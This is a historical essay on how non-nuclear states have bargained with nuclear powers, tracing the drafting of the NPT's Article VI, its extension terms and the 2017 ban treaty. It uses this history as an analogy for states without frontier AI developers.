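# Non-Nuclear States' Leverage over Nuclear Powers, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Ban Treaty, and What It Suggests for AI

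## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban treaty and the states that signed them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, five states kept theirs, and all of them promised to negotiate on disarmament. It entered into force in 1970. In 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty), which outlaws the weapons for the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Non-nuclear states have tried to change what nuclear powers do mainly through these two treaties.

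Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026). The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons.

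Nearly every country is a party to the NPT. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose announced withdrawal in 2003 lawyers still dispute. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, nor did South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons and became independent only in 2011. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that all four could join only as non-nuclear states, which for India, Israel and Pakistan would mean disarming first.

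### What the NPT asks of each side

Articles I and II together prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear state to get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article I does not limit the size of the five states' own arsenals. States have disputed for decades whether it permits a nuclear power to station its weapons on an ally's soil. In *The management of NPT diplomacy* (2010), Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 NPT conference and took part in many of the negotiations he describes, recalls that parties were already arguing in 1980 over whether such "nuclear sharing" breached Articles I and II.

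Article III requires each non-nuclear state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the state does not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless these safeguards apply.

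In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. This was meant as an inducement, but the plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs if they are run for longer or configured differently. A state can therefore get close to having a weapon using equipment that the treaty allows it to own.

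Under Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament, meaning the dismantling of armed forces generally. Mexico and other non-nuclear states fought for the clause during the drafting. It specifies no deadline or number of warheads and creates no inspectorate. It also binds all parties, so a nuclear power can point out that non-nuclear states have obligations under it too. Lawyers disagree about how much it demands. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a legal analysis of the clause, begins by acknowledging that the nature and exact scope of the obligation are uncertain. A government can claim to comply by taking part in talks, though critics can reply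 that talks which never produce anything are not in good faith.

Dhanapala describes the result as a treaty that sets prohibitions for the non-nuclear states and gives advice to the nuclear ones. That seems right, and it accounts for much of the resentment since. The non-nuclear states accepted obligations that took effect at once and that inspectors can verify, in exchange for the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate. In a report for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Marianne Hanson calls the treaty remarkably successful overall but also highly fragile. Hanson (2026) attributes part of the fragility to these inequalities and to a growing sense of grievance among non-nuclear states, above all in the Global South.

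Article VIII makes the treaty nearly impossible to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore veto any change to Article VI. Article VIII also provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, with others to follow at five-year intervals if a majority asked for them.

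Article X governs withdrawal and the treaty's duration. A party may withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". According to Dhanapala, the United States introduced this clause, Egypt, Burma, Brazil and Nigeria helped shape the final wording, and the negotiators were thinking mostly of a state that leaves because others are breaking their obligations. On that reading, withdrawal was a remedy for the states that had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Article X also gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, after which a majority would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. That was the only scheduled occasion on which the non-nuclear states could jointly have withheld a long extension, though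 each state can still withdraw on its own.

### The ban treaty

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban treaty does not divide its parties into classes. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces it to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that argued for disarmament because of what a nuclear war would do to people. UN members adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another state's weapons or assist anyone in a forbidden activity, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting at Headquarters*. They must help victims of nuclear use and testing. At the end of November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26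 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend its first review conference that week, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026).

### Latent states, umbrella states and the Non-Aligned majority

The legal category "non-nuclear state" includes Iran, Japan and South Africa. They have little in common when it comes to pressing a nuclear power, because each could withdraw something different.

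Latent states are those that could build the bomb if they chose to. Nuclear powers badly want them to hold back, and they can refuse. When the UN General Assembly voted on the NPT's text in 1968, India, Brazil and Argentina were among the states that abstained, according to the list the IAEA printed with the treaty. All three had nuclear ambitions. Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s, and India went on to build a weapon.

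Iran is the current example. On 28 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, an Iranian lawmaker said colleagues had submitted a fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT (Iran International, *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran*, 2026). Its sponsors relied on Article X. They argued that membership had protected neither the country nor its inspected nuclear sites from attack, though a spokesman for the parliament's security committee said Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). In late November the committee's chairman was still saying that parliament was ready to pass such a law as soon as the leadership decided on it (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026).

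Spending eight months threatening to leave the treaty without leaving makes sense if the threat is worth more than leaving. A state that leaves can no longer threaten to, and it gives its enemies a reason to strike. But being close to a bomb, which gave Iran something to bargain with, also made it a target. The United States and Israel bombed the sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025 and attacked again in 2026, while Iran was a party to the treaty. The US delegate to the NPT conference that spring called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" with uranium enriched beyond any civilian purpose; Iran denied having any nuclear activity to attack.

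Umbrella states, which include most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. They could refuse to host bases or deployments, or withhold political support, and a nuclear power would find an ally's refusal harder to ignore than a critic's speech. They seldom use this leverage because they want the protection. Japan's position is the most uncomfortable, since it presses for disarmament while depending on American nuclear weapons. At the NPT's 2026 review conference, its delegate recalled that Japan is the only country to have suffered atomic bombings in war, and welcomed a joint statement by 116 states on disarmament education. In the same speech she backed an American proposal on procedure, which China and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*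 (2026). Umbrella states' reliance on their allies may be changing. Kommersant describes American allies in Europe and Asia as having reason to doubt the umbrella, and reports growing talk of new nuclear powers. An umbrella state that begins to consider building its own bomb gains the bargaining position of a latent state, but also takes on the same danger.

The Non-Aligned majority has no bomb programme to restrain and no nuclear ally to rely on. The Non-Aligned Movement began in 1961 as a summit of 25 countries that wanted to belong to neither Cold War bloc. It now has about 120 members, and its leverage comes from that number. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly. The rules of NPT review conferences allow voting, but the parties by custom decide by consensus, so even a small group can block a final document. The movement's members can withhold their agreement, and with it the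 impression that the world consents to the nuclear order.

South Africa is a good but unusual example. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, describes it as the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). This history lets it speak about giving up nuclear weapons with an authority no other state has, but it cannot very plausibly threaten to rebuild them. It therefore works by arguing, voting and chairing meetings, and in 2026 it presided over the ban treaty's first review conference.

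A majority's influence depends on its unity, and Francesca Giovannini, who directs Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, thinks the Non-Aligned Movement is losing its unity. In *Leading by Norms* (2024), she credits the Movement's Cold War influence to a shared position on colonialism, poverty and the arms race that outweighed its members' quarrels. She criticizes its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for security assurances. Many Non-Aligned governments said little, and South Africa joined military exercises with Russia and China. Such conduct weakens a group whose main asset is moral standing.

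These classes overlap. Iran belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. Japan has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to count as latent. South Africa has been in more than one class within a lifetime.

### Leverage, and how to tell whether it worked

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by withholding something it wants or imposing a consequence it wishes to avoid. A non-nuclear state might withhold a signature, a vote to extend a treaty, an air base or its continued restraint. The consequences it can impose are mostly political and legal, such as an adverse court opinion or delegitimisation, which means making a weapon shameful or unlawful in the eyes of others so that it is harder to keep. A nuclear power that disarms because it has come to agree with its critics has responded to persuasion rather than leverage, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

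Whether pressure worked depends on what it changed. It may have changed words, such as declarations, final documents and the way a government describes its own policy. It may have changed procedures, such as what a government must attend, report on or open to inspection. Or it may have changed conduct, which here means warheads, nuclear tests and deployments.

The review conferences are a procedural gain for the non-nuclear states. Article VIII guaranteed only one conference and required a majority of the parties to request any others. According to the United Nations, the parties made the conferences a regular five-year event and reaffirmed this in 1995 and 2000. The nuclear powers must now return every five years to hear complaints about Article VI, though they do not have to act on them.

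Some nuclear-weapon states have endorsed the test-ban treaty without ratifying it. At the 2000 review conference, all the parties present, including nuclear-weapon states, agreed on thirteen "practical steps" towards Article VI. The first was the early entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion and takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. The United States Senate had voted against ratification seven months earlier. The United States and China have still not ratified the treaty, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The last draft of the 2026 NPT conference's final document still listed the treaty's entry into force as a goal, but the conference did not adopt the draft. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Daryl Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, concluded from that conference that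 the NPT has plenty of rhetorical support but little follow-through.

Nuclear testing did largely stop. When Giovannini wrote in January 2024, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium, and she gives non-nuclear states much of the credit. But the treaty's five nuclear powers had halted their tests by 1996, so the promise of 2000 cannot have been the cause. Earlier pressure may have been, or the nuclear powers may have had reasons of their own. Any claim that non-nuclear states changed the nuclear powers' conduct faces this difficulty, since a government may scrap warheads because they are old rather than because other states pressed it to.

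The other caution is that wording matters to governments. Over four drafts in 2026, criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals disappeared from the text, as did a sentence saying that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Governments would be unlikely to fight over sentences that had no consequences for them, though getting a sentence into the text does not by itself reduce arsenals.

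### Why compare this with AI

A few states, chiefly the United States and China, are home to the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The worst accidents with such systems would cross borders, but most other governments have little say in how developers build or release them. Non-nuclear states have been in a similar position since 1945, exposed to fallout and to wars they would not have started. They have spent some sixty years trying to get a say by signing treaties, refusing to sign them, voting, and outlawing nuclear weapons. Theirs is one of the longest records of what states can obtain from the owners of a dangerous technology they do not own themselves. The comparison with AI concerns bargaining power, meaning what a state that builds no frontier AI could withhold from one that does, and whether the developer state would miss it. The use of AI in nuclear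 command systems, which diplomats at the 2026 NPT conference discussed as a risk to nuclear stability, is a separate question.

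## How non-nuclear states won Article VI before signing

Non-nuclear states had the most leverage before they signed the NPT, because they had not yet given anything up. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the treaty, produced a draft in 1967 with no disarmament article. By the time the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, the other states had won one, along with a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy, a provision for regular reviews, and a date on which the treaty would need renewing. They did not get a commitment to any particular disarmament measure, or a right to leave if the nuclear powers did nothing.

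### From the Irish resolution to the draft of August 1967

Ireland raised the idea of a non-proliferation treaty at the UN General Assembly in 1959 and submitted a new resolution in each of the next two years. According to Robert Lambert's chapter on the treaty in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a secret internal history since declassified, the United States feared that such a treaty might interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements and voted against Ireland's 1960 text. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a third version, resolution 1665. It outlined an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and states without them would not make or acquire any. It did not limit how many weapons the nuclear powers could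 build for themselves.

The United States and the Soviet Union then spent years on a different dispute, over whether the treaty should allow a "multilateral force", a nuclear force that NATO allies would own jointly. The United States wanted to keep that option. The Soviet Union saw it as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb and would not accept a treaty that allowed it. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a study of how Article VI came about, dates the settlement to late 1966, when the superpowers had abandoned the force and left NATO's existing arrangements in place.

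Meanwhile, the non-nuclear states raised their demands. In November 1965 the Assembly passed resolution 2028, which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty was also to be a step towards general disarmament and particularly nuclear disarmament, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Nobody defined the balance, but any state that disliked a one-sided draft could now cite the resolution against it.

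The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee drafted the treaty in Geneva. Its members were five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic). France had a seat but stayed away. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee and settled most of the wording in private before the other members saw it.

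On 24 August 1967 the two co-chairmen presented identical drafts. Both declared an intention to end the nuclear arms race "at the earliest possible date", but only in the preamble, which sets out aims rather than duties. Another paragraph of the preamble made the elimination of nuclear weapons part of a future treaty on general and complete disarmament, which neither superpower thought it could realistically negotiate. The non-proliferation treaty itself was to last forever. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an explanatory note that American embassies gave to foreign governments, pointed out that the eight non-aligned members had themselves suggested a declaration of intention a year earlier. Those members soon asked for more than a declaration.

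### Mexico's article and what the co-chairmen did to it

On 19 September 1967 Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador to the committee, proposed turning the aim into an obligation. Mexico had played a key part in making Latin America a nuclear-free zone. Castañeda called the draft satisfactory on the whole but said, using the wording of resolution 2028, that it lacked an acceptable balance of obligations. Along with the disarmament article, he proposed articles on civilian nuclear energy, peaceful nuclear explosions and nuclear-free zones. At the same meeting the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, described his government's new plan for a limited anti-missile system. Non-aligned delegates took the plan as a sign that the nuclear powers would go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

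William Burr's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018), published by the National Security Archive, collects the American telegrams and memoranda. Readers can use them to follow the rewriting almost day by day.

Castañeda's list of measures was dropped first. It had named a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles and the elimination of the weapons and their means of delivery. On 2 October Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, agreed that naming specific measures was undesirable. Fisher told British, Canadian and Italian colleagues that he could not reach agreement with Moscow on any list. He would also have had difficulty getting Washington to accept one, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission by then opposed a comprehensive test ban, according to the U.S.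 Department of State history.

Mexico's phrase "with all speed and perseverance" was deleted next. The American delegation had warned on 28 September that states might use it at review conferences to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. This warning clearly explains why Article VI has no timetable.

Washington's redraft of 5 October then extended the duty from nuclear-weapon states to all parties. It also called for "verifiable" agreements, but the Soviet delegation refused the word. Its diplomats said talk of verification might make non-nuclear states suspicious of an article whose purpose was partly "to make points" with them. Washington settled for "effective measures". It also did not want to endorse giving up nuclear weapons while Soviet conventional forces outmatched NATO's, so the draft that the co-chairmen presented on 18 January 1968 used "disarmament" instead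 of "nuclear disarmament".

Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, told the committee on 8 February that the nuclear powers' obligations had become considerably weaker than in Mexico's text. She asked to add the word "nuclear" before "disarmament" and the phrase "at an early date" to the article, and to mention the test ban in the preamble. The State Department was relieved that her requests were so moderate and told its delegation to accept them, mainly to win support from non-aligned states. Moscow agreed on 10 March. The next day, a British change from "regarding" to "relating to" gave the sentence its final wording.

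| | Mexico, September 1967 | US–Soviet draft, January 1968 | Final text, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | "Each nuclear-weapon State Party" | "Each of the Parties" | "Each of the Parties" |
| Towards what | "to arrive at further agreements" | "on effective measures" | "on effective measures" |
| Measures named | Test ban, end of manufacture, liquidation of stockpiles, elimination of weapons and delivery vehicles | None; end of the arms race and "disarmament" | None; end of the arms race and "nuclear disarmament" |
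| How fast | "with all speed and perseverance" | No wording on speed | "at an early date", for the arms race only |
| General disarmament | Agreement on a treaty | Negotiations on a treaty | Negotiations on a treaty |

Two of the changes in the table are easy to overlook. Mexico's draft required the nuclear powers to negotiate "to arrive at" agreements, while the final text requires them to negotiate "on" measures, which makes it easier to argue that talking is enough, although the International Court of Justice later took a more demanding view. The other change favoured the non-nuclear states. Under the August preamble, nuclear weapons would be eliminated only under a treaty on general disarmament. After Sweden's changes, Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately, so a nuclear power cannot so easily argue that it must wait for general disarmament.

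The bargaining went on until the General Assembly voted. Alfonso García Robles, Mexico's representative, reported that Latin American countries had prepared further changes and that the superpowers accepted some of them (García Robles (1968), in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*). American diplomats had tried to head off new Mexican amendments and only partly succeeded. In one late addition to the preamble, the parties declared their intention to "undertake effective measures in the direction of nuclear disarmament". On 12 June 1968, 95 states voted for a resolution that "commended" the treaty. Its sponsors had chosen that word over "endorsed" so that undecided governments could vote for it too.

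### Why the package deals failed

India and Sweden had wanted something much firmer. Vishnu Trivedi, India's ambassador, wanted a treaty that would require every party, including the nuclear powers, to stop making nuclear weapons, and would also require the nuclear powers to negotiate a programme of reductions. Myrdal's original package combined the non-proliferation treaty with a comprehensive test ban and an end to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs are made from. Romania, the only communist member of the committee that did not support the draft, proposed that the parties meet and decide what to do if the nuclear powers had not adopted specific disarmament measures within five years.

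The Americans, British and Soviets replied that insisting on such measures would make a treaty impossible. This was convenient for them, but it was probably true. The two superpowers disagreed about verification, and the American government was divided over testing. When Japan's foreign minister pressed him, Secretary of State Dean Rusk added that disarmament was hard to promise while China and France stayed out of the talks. Making the treaty depend on a test ban would have delayed it until the ban was agreed, and other states could have built the bomb in the meantime.

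Castañeda accepted this reasoning. He told the committee that writing in specific measures for the near future would amount to opposing the treaty's existence. He offered what he called an "imperfect obligation", a real duty that nobody can enforce. Harries notes that he used the phrase when he introduced his own draft, which had a list and a demand for speed. The final article is weaker still. By February 1968 Sweden had accepted the reasoning too, and Myrdal conceded that states could hardly bind themselves in law to reach agreements and that listing measures would be counterproductive. She did try to give the clause a sanction by making a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the powers refused.

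India never agreed to the treaty. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told a Canadian diplomat in April 1968 that it merely consolidated the position of "the nuclear haves and have nots". India wanted a credible guarantee against China, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a thermonuclear one in June 1967. Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, expected India to demand a treaty lasting only five years and separate guarantees from both superpowers. He doubted that the United States could offer them. In a December 1967 memorandum, quoted in the continuation of the internal history (U.S. Department of State (2018)), he advised Rusk that India's abstention would not be fatal and that Washington might as well accept it gracefully.

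It is hard to know how much of India's demand was sincere. Harries observes that some of the states pressing hardest for disarmament also wanted to keep a nuclear option, and that India was already moving towards weapons by the mid-1960s. The nuclear powers were certain to refuse the demand, which suited a government that did not want to sign. India may also have meant it, since Chinese disarmament would have removed India's main reason for wanting a bomb.

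### Why Washington conceded anything

American officials had expected to make some concessions. In April 1967 Owen wrote to Rusk about other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" and suggested strengthening the preamble. Fisher agreed that these countries would sign more readily if they saw that the nuclear powers seriously intended to reverse the arms race. In Tokyo that May, foreign minister Takeo Miki told William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, that non-nuclear countries would be hard to persuade to join unless the nuclear powers committed to scaling down their arsenals and eventually disarming. Foster offered a statement of intentions and a conference to review progress.

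As late as 22 September, Archibald Alexander, then acting director of Foster's agency, was still advising that a disarmament article would be "non-negotiable" because of verification. Less than three weeks later, Foster called the Mexican amendments "the fall-back for which we have been preparing". The delegation in Geneva had explained that many non-aligned states would treat the response to Mexico as a test of whether the superpowers meant to force the text on them, and that allies wanted a stronger commitment too. A West German diplomat said that an article on disarmament would be welcome in Bonn. Mexico's proposal let Washington satisfy both groups, and it came from a government that wanted the treaty to succeed.

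The non-nuclear states could also cause trouble over procedure. The co-chairmen wanted the General Assembly's approval and had agreed that the treaty would need about forty ratifications besides those of the nuclear signatories before it took effect. By November 1967 the Swedish delegation was reporting "deep and growing resentment" at the way the co-chairmen had held up everyone's amendments. Pakistan had meanwhile started a movement for a conference of non-nuclear states, which Brazil, Italy and Nigeria wanted to hold in March 1968, before the Assembly could take up the finished treaty. The superpowers opposed the conference, but it had more support than they had expected, and they agreed to it on condition that it wait until August. State Department analysts later listed the conference among the likely reasons why Moscow stopped haggling and submitted a complete draft in January.

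The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by accepting Article VI. Roshchin remarked that the two sides would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway, so there was no harm in a treaty that acknowledged it. A test ban and a halt to fissile material production were already on the agenda. At the National Security Council in March 1968, barely two weeks after the text of Article VI was final, Foster raised the question of what would come after the treaty. He mentioned a proposal to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, which he thought might ease some of the pressure on the United States over the test ban. Burr adds that neither the test ban nor the production halt was making progress at the time.

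### The 25-year term

American allies led the opposition to a permanent treaty. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger of West Germany said he had a responsibility to younger Germans not to bind them forever. Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's ambassador to the committee, called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and asked for a more flexible steel one. Italy wanted a renewable fifteen-year term, and its president later suggested twenty years. Rusk answered that Moscow would probably not accept less than twenty-five.

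American diplomats first tried to offer reviews instead of a time limit, promoting Japan's proposal for a conference every five years. British officials had already prepared a similar argument for the West Germans, that a review would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, and the treaty contains no answer. The Soviet Union resisted repeated reviews until March 1968, arguing that they contradicted the idea of a permanent treaty.

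The allies kept pressing, and in December 1967 Foster proposed that a conference meet after 25 years and that each state then be free to leave. In January the Soviets accepted the conference and the 25 years but removed the individual right to leave. A majority would instead decide whether the treaty continued indefinitely or for a further fixed period. Fisher objected that a state's ability to leave would then depend on the majority or on the ordinary withdrawal clause. He presented the Soviet wording anyway so that the draft would be complete, and it went into Article X.

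Germany and Italy had asked for each state to be able to leave the treaty on its own, but they got a collective vote on whether to extend it. The change mattered more to other states than to them. An individual exit would have been most useful to the few countries able to build a bomb, while a vote gave every party a say, including the non-aligned majority. Harries calls the treaty's limited term a pressure valve because it made the non-nuclear states' sacrifice look at least somewhat conditional. The term remained limited until the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995.

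### Civilian nuclear energy as part of the price

Article IV was a separate concession to the non-nuclear states, and part of it was already in the August draft. According to the U.S. Department of State note, the article came from suggestions by non-nuclear countries, and the idea originated in the treaty that created Latin America's nuclear-free zone. Washington had wanted to hold the article back and offer it later, but the Soviets persuaded the Americans to include the text at once.

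In that version the parties had a right to develop nuclear energy and to take part in exchanges of information. Mexico proposed going further and giving states that were able to help a "duty to contribute" to nuclear energy in non-nuclear countries, in a text that the American delegation cabled home on 18 September (U.S. Department of State). Fisher and Roshchin both rejected "duty", which the American delegation feared would create an open-ended obligation, and the co-chairmen replaced it with a promise to cooperate in contributing. At the General Assembly stage, Nigeria got the co-chairmen to add a promise to "facilitate" the exchange of equipment and materials as well as information, and African and Latin American states obtained a reference to the needs of developing areas.

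In August 1967, Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material to non-nuclear states below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The American delegation called this an expensive "bribe" for signatures and expected the United States to pay more of it than the Soviet Union. The Soviets also disliked the plan but preferred to let others defeat it.

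Mexico also asked for access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for excavation. The powers agreed to make any benefits available at low cost. This became Article V, which has had almost no practical effect. Brazil wanted the right to build such explosives itself, which the powers refused because the devices are indistinguishable from bombs. After Brazil attacked the draft in the committee, Foster suggested warning it that its nuclear cooperation with the United States might suffer, but Washington decided that a harsh reaction would only harden Brazilian opposition.

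### A bargaining example

A simple illustrative model helps explain who got what. Suppose a state gains *b* if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and they will forgo them only if it does too. By signing, it loses *s* in status and future options. If *b* is larger than *s*, the state benefits from signing even without concessions, so its threat to refuse is not credible. If *s* is larger, it will sign only for concessions worth at least *s* − *b*. The nuclear powers will give up no more than *V*, the harm they expect if that state builds the bomb.

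| | *b* | *s* | Lowest price (*s* − *b*) | *V* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-aligned state | 8 | 3 | None needed | 1 | Signs without payment |
| West Germany | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 | A deal at any price from 3 to 12 |
| India | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | No deal |

A small state with no prospect of a bomb gives up little by joining the treaty and gains a safer region. The nuclear powers know this, and they would not worry much if it stayed out anyway.

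West Germany was capable of building a bomb, a prospect Moscow dreaded, and Roshchin told Foster that West German membership in the treaty was essential. Washington and Moscow therefore worked hard to meet West Germany's concerns, above all over Article III. Negotiators spent far more time on how international inspectors would work alongside Euratom, the European Community's own inspection body, than on disarmament. President Lyndon Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. Bonn still hesitated and signed only in 1969.

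India had the most credible threat of the three but got nothing for it. Its *b* was low and its *s* was high because China already had the bomb and would not give it up. To close the gap, the powers would have had to concede more than they thought preventing an Indian bomb was worth. Owen's advice to accept India's absence gracefully implies that *V* was not large enough.

On these numbers small states should have won nothing, yet Mexico wrote the first draft of Article VI. Part of the explanation is that the nuclear powers needed votes and ratifications from many small states, even though they could do without any one of them. A promise in a treaty also goes to every signatory at once. Suppose a disarmament clause makes the inequality look temporary, and so lowers *s* by 2 for every state. A hesitant state with *b* at 5 and *s* at 6 would have stayed out without the clause, but now it signs.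 The extra inducement needed to sign falls from 3 to 1 for West Germany and from 12 to 10 for India, which is still too much. The nuclear powers give up little for the added signatures as long as the clause commits them to nothing specific. If it obliged them to stop testing, they would have to weigh that loss against the signatures it brought in.

The example leaves out how states affect one another. The National Security Archive describes a "chain reaction" in which Pakistan would not join without India, and neither Argentina nor Chile would join without Brazil. Each refusal lowers *b* for the neighbours and makes their own threats more credible. This gave the powers a reason to keep even minor states content, since losing some members might lead to losing more.

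### Was there a grand bargain?

Diplomats often describe the NPT as a "grand bargain" in which most states gave up the bomb and the nuclear powers promised to disarm. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, likewise says the non-nuclear states demanded a commitment to nuclear disarmament "in return for" their own undertaking. On this broad reading, a nuclear power that keeps its arsenal indefinitely has benefited from the bargain without keeping its own promise.

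Christopher Ford, an American official who handled non-proliferation under George W. Bush, argued for a narrower reading of Article VI in a 2007 article, *Debating Disarmament*. According to Harries, Ford stresses that states tried during the negotiations to link abstention from nuclear weapons to specific disarmament measures, and that the negotiators explicitly rejected the link. On this reading, Article VI would require governments to pursue talks in good faith, and the non-nuclear states' duties would not depend on how the talks went.

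Harries takes a position between them. He agrees with Ford that the link failed, but he thinks the promise was still necessary because governments could not otherwise have defended at home a treaty that gave them what one American official called "third-class nuclear status". In his view, most states thought the inequality was unjust but the spread of nuclear weapons was worse, so they signed a treaty with a weak promise that they expected to have some effect.

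The negotiating record favours Ford on the legal question. The powers rejected the packages, Romania's five-year deadline and Sweden's ground for withdrawal, and they removed Mexico's wording on speed so that nobody could hold them to it. A state that wanted to cite Article VI as a reason to stop complying with the treaty would find very little support in this history.

Harries's account fits the evidence best, while Ford's leaves out too much of the politics. In papers they expected to stay secret, American officials told one another that they needed to make the treaty more balanced to get signatures. Officials made similar arguments in public. Foster told the committee in March 1968 that everyone agreed the treaty should lead to further nuclear disarmament, and the British minister Fred Mulley said the treaty would not last without some. Since their governments said these things to win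 votes, they have little reason to complain when the states whose votes they sought remember them.

It is harder to establish whether the promise won any signatures. The evidence comes almost entirely from American files, which record what officials in Washington believed other governments wanted. Burr acknowledges this and suggests that archives elsewhere might show how far the Mexican amendments changed anyone's mind. He notes that some non-nuclear states may already have decided that the treaty would make their regions safer. The amendments did not sway India, and West Germany needed much more than Article VI. The term "grand bargain" also overstates the importance of this deal, since the treaty depended just as much on the compromises over Euratom and NATO's nuclear arrangements.

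Non-nuclear states could have tested what their signatures were worth by withholding them. At an April 1968 symposium held by Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, several participants proposed that these states hold back their signatures, or at least their ratifications, until the nuclear powers had taken one or two significant steps towards disarmament. An Indian participant wanted a right to leave the treaty after seven years if progress was insufficient. Few governments tried anything of the kind. More than fifty countries signed alongside the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on 1 July, and more than ninety had signed by the end of the year.

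## The 1995 vote to make the treaty permanent

Most non-nuclear states gave up their bargaining position when they signed the treaty, and they regained some of it in 1995. The negotiators had agreed in 1968 on a 25-year term, so the parties had to meet and decide how much longer the treaty would last. Article X(2) left the decision to a majority of all the parties. There were 178, so any extension needed 90 votes, and the five nuclear-weapon states had no veto.

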